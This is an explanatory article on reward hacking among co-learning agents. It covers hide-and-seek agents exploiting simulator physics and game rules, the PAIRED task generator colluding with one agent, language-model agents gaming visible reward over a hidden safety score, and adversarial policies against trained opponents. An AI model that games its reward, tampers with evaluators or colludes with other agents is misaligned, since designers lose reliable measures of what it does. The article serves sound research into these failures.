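# Reward hacking through other learning agents: exploited opponents, partners and evaluators, and exploits that emerge in self-play

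## How other learning agents create new ways to hack a reward

Reward hacking occurs when a learning system gains reward through loopholes in how that reward is produced, at the expense of what its designers wanted. The term is used in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. The best-known cases involve a single agent and a poorly designed score. But researchers also train agents together, as opponents in a game, as partners on a team, or with one model grading another's work. Each agent's reward then depends partly on how the others behave, so it can learn to gain reward by exploiting their habits and mistakes in ways the designers didn't intend.

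### Several agents in one environment

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action. Its policy sets the probabilities of its next action based on what it has seen and done so far. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes reinforcement learning as adding a reward function, which gives the agent a number at each step. The agent's objective is to maximise either the average of these numbers or the return, a sum that gives later numbers less weight. J(π) is the average return of policy π.

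With several agents the usual model is the Markov game, which *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) traces to Shapley in 1953 and Littman in 1994. In each state of the game every agent i gets its own observation and picks its own action. The actions of all the agents together fix the probabilities of the next state, and each agent then collects its own reward, which may also depend on what everybody did. Agent i's expected return is therefore

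J_i(π_i, π_−i),

where π_i is its own policy and π_−i stands for the policies of all the others. In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss; on a team, all the agents may receive the same reward.

If the other agents' policies, π_−i, are fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the other agents are part of the environment. In joint training, the other agents are co-learners, meaning agents or models that train at the same time, and every update to one of them changes the problem that the rest have to solve.

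### Proxy rewards and two ways to hack them

In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for winning alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score instead. The score is then the proxy reward, the signal that training maximises, and it is meant to stand for the intended objective, which is winning. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour.

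In specification gaming, an agent exploits a flaw in what is rewarded, without interfering with the reward process itself. An agent trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the process that computes or delivers the reward, including its inputs. Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory use this to raise its own score. Leike and colleagues, who give this example, thought in 2018 that the known cases of tampering were somewhat contrived.

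Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates reward hacking with training and studies specification gaming after deployment. The problem also occurs in language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of classic reinforcement learning safety tests into text. Without any training on the tasks, models reached high visible reward but did poorly on a hidden safety score. Prompting them to explore and assigning finer-grained credit to individual actions did not remove the pattern.

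### When a proxy is hackable, and with whom

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they present as the first formal definition. Take a set of policies and an environment. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. The definition does not require that training would ever make that change. It is also symmetric, so swapping the two rewards does not affect whether it is met.

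In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but has a lower true value (1 versus 2). If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, a higher proxy reward never comes with a lower true value.

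Cases as benign as that one are rare. When the set includes every policy that can choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each combination of state and action, so both returns are linear functions of the same visit counts. Unless the two functions increase in the same direction, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. For finite sets of policies, some non-trivial unhackable proxy does exist, subject to a condition on the visit counts that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added as a correction.

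The definition does not mention other agents, but they are part of agent i's environment, so whether something counts as reward hacking depends on who they are. Suppose an agent can choose between two policies, A and B, and trains with one of two partners, P or Q. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Proxy with P | True value with P | Proxy with Q | True value with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
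| Policy A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Policy B | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

With P, moving from A to B raises the proxy from 5 to 8 but lowers the true value from 5 to 2, which is a hack. With Q, the same move lowers the proxy by 1, so training does not encourage it. A designer who tested this reward with Q would find nothing wrong with it. If a partner starts out like Q and becomes more like P as it learns, a reward that was sound early in training becomes hackable later, even though no one has changed it.

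In StarCraft II, a team of agents learned a reward hack that works only against enemies whose shields regrow. Researchers rewarded the agents for damage to enemy units' shields and health. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regrow their shields. In an account published by Dharna and colleagues, Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, says the agents stopped finishing off these units and instead let the shields recover so that they could shoot them down again.

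Some researchers find the definition by Skalse and colleagues too strict, since a single bad pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues give a milder definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. With A as the reference, and assuming the correlation holds, the invented example is still a hack with P and harmless with Q.

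### Best responses, self-play and autocurricula

A best response is the policy that earns the most reward against a fixed set of other policies. That reward is usually a proxy, so the best response to a partner can also be a reward hack. If every agent in a game plays a best response to the rest, the game is at a Nash equilibrium, and no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. An opponent's exploitability is the amount that a best response can win against it beyond the value of the game. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, learning a best response is computationally harder than learning an approximate equilibrium. An agent may therefore train for a long time beside an exploitable co-learner before it finds the exploit.

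Self-play trains an agent against or with copies, or past versions, of itself. In the simplest version, given as an algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two players take turns learning a best response to the other's latest policy. In a variant called fictitious self-play, each player responds to an even mixture of all the earlier policies. Self-play is attractive because the opponent is always at about the right strength. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) add in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that the agent learns to exploit its own errors and so has to correct them in the next round. However, errors that no copy exploits remain uncorrected, and an agent that forgets its old policies can lose to one it used to beat, so successful systems usually keep a large and varied stock of past opponents.

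An autocurriculum is the sequence of new tasks that agents learning together create for one another as each adapts to the others. Leibo and colleagues, who coined the word, illustrate it with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge of the board, and once the player finds it there is nothing more to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the same board can occupy people for millennia. In joint training, each player's improvement makes the other's current policy less effective, which pushes the other into situations it would not otherwise have visited. The process can also go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each move loses to another. This matters for reward hacking because it widens the search. An agent that has settled on a decent policy may never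 come near a given flaw in its reward or its simulator, but an opponent that keeps defeating its old strategies forces it to keep searching for new ones.

### Where an exploit can enter

The terms of the Markov game show where to look for an exploit.

- The shared environment decides how actions lead to new states, and a simulator may decide this wrongly. The standard example is "box surfing", in which simulated hide-and-seek players learned to ride on top of boxes. A lone agent could use such a bug as well; competition makes it worth finding.
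- Another agent's policy, part of π_−i, can have weaknesses. An opponent may collapse in an unfamiliar position, or a partner may do all the work. These exploits pay best when the other agent has stopped adapting.
- The co-learner's learning rule turns today's π_−i into tomorrow's. An agent may accept a loss now because the other's next update will leave it easier to exploit. Freeze the co-learner and this route closes.
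- A co-learner may act as the evaluator, so that its judgement is agent i's reward. Whatever it wrongly marks as good then becomes a flaw in the reward function, and the flaws move as the evaluator learns.
- The other agents have reward and observation channels of their own. An agent that can alter what its co-learners see, or what they earn, can steer them without touching its own reward; incentive diagrams, graphs of the variables an agent gains by influencing, help to find such openings.

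A real failure may involve more than one of these. PAIRED (Dennis et al., 2020) trains three learners at once: a generator that builds tasks, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, that attempt them. The generator and the antagonist both earn the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. This difference approximates regret, the gap between the best possible performance and the actual one, and is meant to reward tasks that are achievable but that the protagonist cannot yet do. In a test on a robot-control task, the generator could change the resistance of the robot's joints during an episode. It appeared to distinguish between the two agents, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easy for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their scores without giving the protagonist the training it needed.

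Dharna and colleagues, who report the case, call this collusion. They say the researchers never fully worked out how the generator told the two agents apart, though the agents may have come to visit different states, which would have identified them. This is a single account of one failed attempt, with no controlled comparison. Still, the reward would have been reasonable if the generator had treated both agents alike. The problem arose because two co-learners could gain from unequal treatment.

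### From one agent to many

The paper that put reward hacking on the research agenda had little to say about co-learners as a danger. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined it as a clever, easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent. Their cleaning robot, which earns reward for seeing no mess, simply closes its eyes. They listed six sources of the problem:

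- goals that the agent can observe only in part
- systems so complicated that exploitable bugs become likely
- abstract rewards that a fallible model has to learn
- Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target
- feedback loops
- the physical embedding of the reward in sensors and circuits

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a second learning agent as a remedy for reward hacking and does not list one among the causes. It argues that the usual reward function is "a static object" that cannot respond when a capable agent tries to game it. A reward function that was itself an agent might be much harder to fool, because it could search for cases that the first agent rates highly and a human would not. The paper adds that the checking agent must be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. Without that advantage, the first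 agent can exploit the checking agent too.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the problem to many agents. Manheim observes that any model of a complex system simplifies it, and that hard optimisation drives the system into regions where the simplification fails. Other agents make this worse because the model has to simplify them too. He derives five failure modes and illustrates most of them with small mathematical models.

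Accidental steering occurs when several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. The simplest model is group over-optimisation. Each agent i has a goal G_i and a metric M_i that serves as its proxy, and the two are related by

M_i = G_i, where M_i ≤ a
M_i = M_i(a) − G_i, where M_i > a.

The metric and the goal are equal up to a threshold a. Above it, the goal equals M_i(a) minus the metric, so raising the metric lowers the goal. Each agent i can raise the metric by α_i, which is less than a, but the α_i add up to more than a. Suppose a is 10 and three agents can each raise the metric by 4. If we read M_i(a) as the metric's value at the threshold, it is also 10. When one agent acts, the metric and the goal both reach 4, and when two act, both reach 8. When all three act, the metric rises to 12 and the goal falls to 10 − 12 = −2.

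If the agents were tested one at a time, the proxy would look perfect, because none of them can reach the threshold alone. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, an agent cannot hack this metric, however hard it pushes, when the other agents push by 4 in total, but it can when they push by 8. Manheim also describes a version in which each agent sees only its own variable while the catastrophe depends on the sum. He compares it to regional fishing fleets that each watch their local catch until the whole fish population collapses.

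His other four modes are these.

- Coordination failure is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible. In his model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, and whatever they spend on bidding they can no longer spend on using it.
- Adversarial misalignment needs an opponent that understands its victim's metric better than the victim does. The opponent steers the victim towards cases where the metric is noisy, so that the option with the highest reading owes much of that reading to luck.
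- Input spoofing and filtering means feeding false evidence into a victim's training data, or hiding true evidence from it, as with fake reviews and private share trades.
- Goal co-option is the most direct: the opponent controls the system on which the victim runs, and changes its reward function, its labels or its output.

Several of these failure modes apply to joint training with little change. Adversarial misalignment applies when an agent has learned where a co-learner's judgement is weak. Spoofing applies when one agent's behaviour is the other's training data, and goal co-option applies when an agent tampers with a co-learner's reward.

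Manheim's scheme fits less well in other places. He counts something as a failure when an agent's behaviour harms its own outcome because of what others do, so he focuses on the victim. In training, the worry is often the exploiter, which collects high reward but leaves its designers with a policy that is good only for beating one weak opponent. He also sets aside cases in which agents coordinate to manipulate the system, which seems to have happened in PAIRED. His models describe agents with fixed metrics, not agents that reshape each other over thousands of updates. He mentions self-play only once, in a parenthesis, where he suspects that feedback based on a mistaken model of the system will reinforce that model. He offers toy models and real-world analogies but no experiments, so his work shows how such failures could arise but not how often training produces them.

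Later taxonomies mostly classify failures by something other than the reward. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) judge that over-optimisation explains only some multi-agent risks. They classify failures by whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed, and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. The three failure modes are miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion between agents that should be competing. They also describe seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these failures, including selection pressures, where training against other agents can produce undesirable dispositions. They exclude risks that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, which rules out ordinary reward hacking, but a reward hack that exists only because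 of another learning agent would qualify. The PAIRED case would count as collusion.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes between existing failures that interaction can make more or less common and new failures that it can create. Competition that drives agents to find a simulator bug belongs to the first group, while exploiting the way a co-learner updates belongs to the second, since a lone agent has no co-learner to exploit. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) explicitly lists multi-agent specification gaming in its catalogue of threats. In one entry, agents that settle questions by majority vote learn from each other's successful tricks. In another, agents that share a reward function all optimise the same flawed metric at once.

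## Physics and rule exploits found by competing agents

The best-documented case of competing agents exploiting a flawed environment is a game of hide-and-seek that the AI company OpenAI ran. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested whether competition alone could teach simulated agents to use tools. It could, but the agents also used some strategies that OpenAI admitted in its announcement it had not known the environment allowed.

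### The rules of the game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a square arena with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and randomly placed walls. The physics simulator MuJoCo computes how everything moves. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40 per cent), the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects. After this preparation phase, every hider earns +1 at each step if all the hiders are out of sight, and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. Leaving penalties aside, an agent's total reward over the remaining 144 steps is therefore between −144 and +144.

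An agent moves by applying a force to itself. It can grab the nearest object, which stays attached until the agent lets go, and it can lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent that goes outside an 18-metre square receives a reward of −10, which cancels the reward from ten steps of successful hiding. The reward has no term for boxes or ramps.

The agents trained by self-play with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO estimates how much better or worse an action turned out than expected, a quantity called the advantage, Â. If l is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

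min(l Â, clip(l, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â),

where clip keeps l between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε was 0.2. Once an update has made a successful action 20 per cent more likely, a further increase brings no extra credit. Policies therefore change in small steps, and an agent has to stumble on at least a weak version of an exploit before training can strengthen it. All the agents shared one policy network, though each acted only on its own observations and memory. Runs with separate networks passed through the same stages but needed more games.

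### Six stages of attack and defence

At first the seekers chase and the hiders run. After about 25 million games, the hiders start building forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place, then sit inside, out of sight. After another 75 million games, the seekers learn to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in. Within another 10 million games, the hiders learn to move the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase, lock them there, and build their fort somewhere else.

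The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The hiders eventually responded by locking the boxes as well as the ramps before they built their shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* dates the start of box surfing slightly later, to almost 390 million games, and this last defence to 458 million.

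Agents can surf on boxes because of two rules in the simulator. The movement action applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground, and grabbing a box fastens the agent to it. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it therefore takes the box along when it moves. A person standing on a crate cannot move it by pulling on it, because the pull on the crate and the push of the person's feet cancel out. The designers needed simple ways for agents to move and carry things, and either rule would be harmless without the other.

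The same two rules were in force from the first game, so they don't explain why surfing took 380 million games to emerge. While the ramps were free, seekers had an easier way into the fort. Suppose that dragging a ramp to the fort works in 80 per cent of games and surfing works in 40 per cent (both figures are invented). A seeker that tries to surf then does worse than one that fetches a ramp, so training makes surfing less likely. Once the hiders lock the ramps away, fetching a ramp never works, and surfing raises the seeker's chances from zero to 40 per cent. In game-theoretic terms, surfing is a best response only when the hiders lock their ramps.

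Box surfing also depended on how the hiders defended against ramps. According to Quanta Magazine, the boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, so the seekers could surf only because they could still climb a ramp that had been locked in place. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler arena, the quadrant environment, with one room in a corner, two boxes and one ramp. Agents cannot lock ramps there, so the hiders pull the ramp into the room and then block the doors with the boxes. Training in this arena produced four stages, ending with ramp defence. A seeker shut out of the room has neither a ramp to climb nor a spare box to ride, which would explain why surfing did not follow.

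The hiders' defence against surfing was also incomplete. Their average reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking them all. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. By contrast, there were only ever two ramps, and the hiders took 10 million games to learn to defend against them.

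### Exploits that did not become a stage

OpenAI's announcement listed several other surprises. Packt Hub's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents*, a trade-press summary, reproduces the list:

- If agents pay no penalty for leaving the arena, hiders in rare cases learn to take a box and run away with it endlessly.
- Hiders abuse the way the simulator handles contact between objects to remove the ramps from the play area altogether.
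- Seekers use a ramp as a launch pad: they charge at a wall with it, and a suitable angle throws them into the air.

Endless running works even when the physics simulation has no faults. The reward depends only on who can see whom, so a hider behind a box far away is out of sight. The designers assumed that the game would stay in the arena, but the reward didn't require it.

Removing the ramps does depend on faulty physics, and it is a stronger defence than locking them. Seekers can still climb a locked ramp, but they can't use one that has left the arena, so this trick would also rule out surfing. The launch helps the seekers instead, by giving them a way to gain height that the designers did not plan. The list does not show how often either exploit appeared or when in training, so it is unclear whether they emerged in response to an opponent's strategy, as surfing did.

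### Trapping the opponents before they can move

The exploits so far use the simulator or the edge of the arena, but in a variant called the food protection game, hiders found one that depends on the other team. The walled game area contains 50 food pellets, seven elongated boxes, three hiders and two seekers. Whenever a seeker collects a pellet, every seeker gains 3 and every hider loses 3. Each game lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move for the first 100, and they must stand still for the last 60 while the seekers collect food.

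Baker and colleagues designed this variant to make the hiders build large forts around as much of the food as possible, but the hiders never built them. After about 70 billion steps of training, they had instead learned to find the seekers during the preparation phase, push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed the seekers while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box and closed the trap without blocking the other two hiders' way out. The hiders also learned to build the wall from two boxes so that the seekers could not escape.

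The hiders exploited the preparation rule, not a physics bug. The rule stops the seekers from acting but does not stop the hiders from moving them. The designers wrote it to give the hiders time to build, and the hiders used it to remove the seekers before play began. Removing them also protects the food very well, so whether it counts as specification gaming depends on whether the intended objective was safe food or large forts.

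Small rule changes in other variants changed what the agents learned. In one, hiders could eat food while they were out of sight, and each pellet they ate reappeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a sixth or a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders built a fort around the whole square, though this took three times as much training at a fifth as at a sixth. At a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The designers could not have predicted these outcomes from the reward, which was the same in all three cases.

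### What the stages depended on

The agents did not always reach the surfing stage. Baker and colleagues kept the amount of data per training update constant and removed sources of variety from the environment.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
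| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

They conclude that randomisation helps new strategies to emerge. A plausible reason is that a few games in a varied set will start with most of an exploit already in place, such as a box lying next to a ramp. But walls have the largest effect in the table, and every row has either random walls or none. Removing the walls reduces variety and also takes away building material, since a hider with a wall behind it needs fewer boxes. The quadrant environment, where the inner walls were fixed and only the doors moved, still produced four stages, which suggests that having walls at all may matter as much as having random ones. Its ramp rules were different, so the comparison is rough.

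The scale of training also mattered. With the default batch of 64,000 short chunks of play per update, the agents took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Batches of 32,000 needed only slightly more games. The paper says that runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 "never converged", but OpenAI's announcement says only that they did not reach ramp defence in the number of games allotted, so they may just have been slow. VentureBeat reports that enlarging the network from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters made learning 2.2 times as efficient in its use of games.

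During training, a separate network estimated how much reward each agent could still expect, using information about the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agent. When the researchers limited this network to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same computing budget never progressed beyond using ramps.

A team with a smaller budget would therefore have seen forts and perhaps ramps, and could reasonably have concluded that the environment had no serious flaws. Even a full-scale run would have missed surfing if it had stopped at 300 million games, well after ramp defence emerged. Finding no exploit in a training run is weak evidence that the environment has none, especially if later runs will be longer.

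### What competition adds

Single agents exploit simulators as well, as the boat that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners did without a learning opponent. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) deliberately produced a similar failure in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They gave agents a curiosity reward that increases with a learned model's error in predicting what will happen next. Then they put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. Since each new channel is unpredictable, an agent can earn reward by changing channels without exploring further. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

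Competition might add a reason to keep searching, since each defence can make a rarer exploit worth using. Hide-and-seek fits this account well, because each new strategy countered the one before it, and the most surprising exploit appeared after the hiders had blocked the easier way in.

The order of events does not prove that competition was necessary, though. Baker and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to train a lone seeker in an arena with a finished fort and ramps already locked at the edge. If that seeker also learned to surf, the opponent's role would have been to set up the scene, which a designer could have done by hand after thinking of it. Their nearest comparison uses agents with no opponent and no fort to enter, which earned more reward for states they had rarely visited. These agents moved the boxes a great deal when the reward counted only box positions,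 but much less when it counted everything they could observe. Curiosity about everything is therefore a poor substitute for competition in this environment, but the comparison does not show what a lone agent with a definite goal would find.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, provide some evidence that the scene matters. They start with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 earns a reward only by winning n rounds in a row, and the game ends as soon as it fails to win a round. If both players play optimally, player 1 wins each round with probability 1/3, so it earns the reward in one game out of 3ⁿ, or one in 59,049 for n = 10. The number of samples needed to learn the game therefore grows exponentially with n. If training can restart from rounds the players have already reached,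 they can learn the last round first and work backwards, and the number of samples needed grows only linearly with n.

Surfing has a similar structure. A seeker has to fetch a box, bring it to a ramp, climb, step across, take hold and ride, and it earns nothing extra until it sees a hider. Random actions will almost never complete this chain from the start of a game, but they have a fair chance from the top of a ramp with a box alongside. Chen and colleagues used this idea in a training method that restarts games from earlier positions, favouring those where the estimated value has just changed a lot or where the two players' estimates disagree. In the quadrant environment, it produced all four stages with half the samples that ordinary self-play needed. The method sped up self-play but did not replace it. If surfing works the same way, an opponent affects a seeker's learning partly by changing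 the positions from which the seeker gets to practise.

The environment also limits what competition can find. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the space of strategies in hide-and-seek is "inherently bounded", and that agents will probably not go beyond the six stages unless someone extends the environment. Once every ramp and box is locked, the seekers have no objects left to use. This limit is in tension with the paper's suggestion that self-play could lead to open-ended growth in complexity, but it is consistent with the idea that defences make rarer exploits worth using, since a defence can't create an exploit that doesn't already exist. Competition also rewards only exploits that help one side against the other, so a flaw that doesn't affect who sees whom could stay hidden for any number of games.

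The later stages don't seem to have made the agents more capable in general. When the researchers retrained the policy from each stage on separate tests, policies from later stages did better on navigation and memory tasks, but on the two building tasks the policy from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as the later ones. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist who was not involved, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the work. He was criticizing its usefulness, but his point also means that an ordinary algorithm found box surfing without any special search for bugs, which is not reassuring for anyone worried about exploits.

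Two learning agents can break a simulator without competing. Burda and colleagues also trained agents to play two-player Pong, a simple tennis game for the Atari console, and rewarded both players only for curiosity, not for scoring. The rallies grew longer until they passed a limit in the emulator, the program that imitates the console. The emulator then cycled through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agents' actions. Rallies in ordinary play would rarely last that long, because one side would score first.

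This case is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the two paddles shared the first layers of one network and so were closer to a single player than to two independent learners. It is also unclear whether the agents gained anything. Random colours are hard to predict and might have earned high reward, like the television in the maze, but Burda and colleagues report only that the change crashed the policy. The case does show that when neither player tries to end a game, joint play can reach parts of a program that nobody has tested.

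### Later versions of the game

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) rebuilt hide-and-seek with agents that fly like drones in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. Seekers learned to chase, and hiders learned to block doors and windows with movable props. The researchers left out ramps because flying agents could go over walls, so their version could not test whether surfing would appear again.

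The replication reports that shelters appeared after about 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original, but the original figure is 25 million games of 240 steps each, or 6 billion steps. The replication also rewarded hiders for each opening they closed and raised the difficulty over four levels. In a comparison without these levels, the hiders had learned only to run away by 3.3 million steps. OpenAI's hiders built forts even though nothing in their reward involved boxes. The replication is therefore better evidence of how to speed up learning with a carefully designed reward than of what competition produces unaided.

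Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, moved the original game to graphics processors, where it runs at over 1.9 million steps per second on a single chip. At that speed, the 380 million games played before surfing appeared, about 91 billion steps, would take roughly 13 hours to simulate. Running and training the agents' networks would take additional time, but a small group could now simulate as much play as it took to expose the flaw in 2019.

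### Repairing the environment

Boundary penalties are the simplest fix. Agents ran endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the arena, and a penalty of −10 is enough to discourage this. In the quadrant environment, agents also lose reward if they take an object outside, which discourages the hiders from getting rid of the ramp. Both penalties target a specific behaviour that the designers can describe in advance.

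In the food protection game, penalties were less effective. The standard version penalized hiders for going too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers in about 35 billion steps, half as many as in the standard version, and one hider stayed inside the trap. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning took 140 billion steps, twice as many as in the standard version. The hiders then stayed near the centre and used a long box as a pole to push the seekers into the corner. The penalty made the exploit harder to find, but the exploit still increased the hiders' reward. A rule against pushing the seekers while they are frozen would have addressed the cause.

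A designer could stop box surfing by changing the simulator so that agents can push themselves only when they are touching the ground, or must release any box they are standing on. Either patch would block surfing completely, which the hiders' own defence did not. But it would also close the seekers' best remaining way into the fort, as the hiders did by locking the ramps, and so reward the seekers for finding another exploit. The ramp launch is an obvious candidate. A designer who patches one bug at a time may therefore need to retrain for a long time after each patch before trusting the result. Baker and colleagues treat surfing and the other exploits as unwanted, and suggest future research into methods for generating environments without them.

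The most varied environments produced surfing, even though randomisation is often used to stop agents from relying on the quirks of one particular simulation. The researchers varied the layout but not the laws of motion, so an agent on a box could push itself along in every game. Training on varied layouts favours strategies that work in all of them, including those that exploit a bug. To make surfing unreliable, the researchers would have had to vary the movement rule itself, for example by switching off the force on airborne agents in some games.

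Someone has to notice an exploit before any of these repairs can be made, and the usual training curves are little help. Because the two teams' rewards are opposed, a rise in the seekers' score may come from better chasing, a bug or the hiders playing worse. Ratings of playing strength, such as those used in chess, show that a policy has improved but not how. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. These measures showed fort building clearly, but when the seekers began to surf, box movement during the main phase rose only slightly.

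## Exploiting the weaknesses of a trained opponent

Box surfing depended on a fault in the simulator, but an agent can also win by exploiting a fault in its opponent's policy, even when the game's rules and physics work as the designers intended. High reward then shows only that the agent can beat that opponent, and it may not have learned to do anything more.

### Measuring exploitability

The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the average payoff a player gets when both sides play optimally. If v is the value to the opponent, the exploitability of a policy π is

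exploitability(π) = max_π′ u(π′, π) − v,

where u(π′, π) is the opponent's average payoff when it plays π′ against π. The policy π′ that reaches the maximum is a best response.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 50 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 25 per cent each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, so they earn an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always playing rock would earn 0, and always playing scissors would earn −0.25. Paper is the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who chooses each move at random a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

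A player who always plays paper has an exploitability of 1, because constant scissors beats it every round. An agent that trained only against the rock-heavy player would learn to play this way, making it four times as exploitable as the player it beats. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can likewise favour brittle agents. It measures exploitability as the average, across players, of what each could gain by changing only its own policy. This average is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

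Computing an exact best response is infeasible in large games such as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states. Researchers instead train an adversary against the policy, and the amount it wins is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), such adversaries won about 1.0 per round against an early version of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, but only about 0.25 against versions trained with more self-play. The agent had become harder to exploit, though a stronger adversary might have won more.

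### Why self-play leaves holes

A policy learns only from the states that its training games reach. In self-play, both players choose moves in the same way, so a position that neither would create never comes up. If a different opponent creates it, the network has to generalize from positions that may differ from it in the one respect that matters. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) expect self-play to have corrected the easily exploited errors, so the ones that remain may be hard to find.

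Self-play can also go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new best response beats the last but is no less exploitable. In theory, fictitious self-play avoids this in two-player zero-sum games because the mixture of past policies converges to a Nash equilibrium. But real training uses approximate best responses and stops after a finite time. It can settle in a local equilibrium, where no small policy change helps either player but a very different policy would win.

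Wang and colleagues cite an argument that real games such as Go become more transitive at high levels of skill, so cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A should fade as players improve. A very strong program would then be unlikely to lose to a bad player.

### Robots that fall over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested this worry on simulated robots. The victims were existing agents that had trained in pairs for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, playing against random old versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training. The adversary earned reward only for winning, and it could observe the victim's actions but not the victim's network weights.

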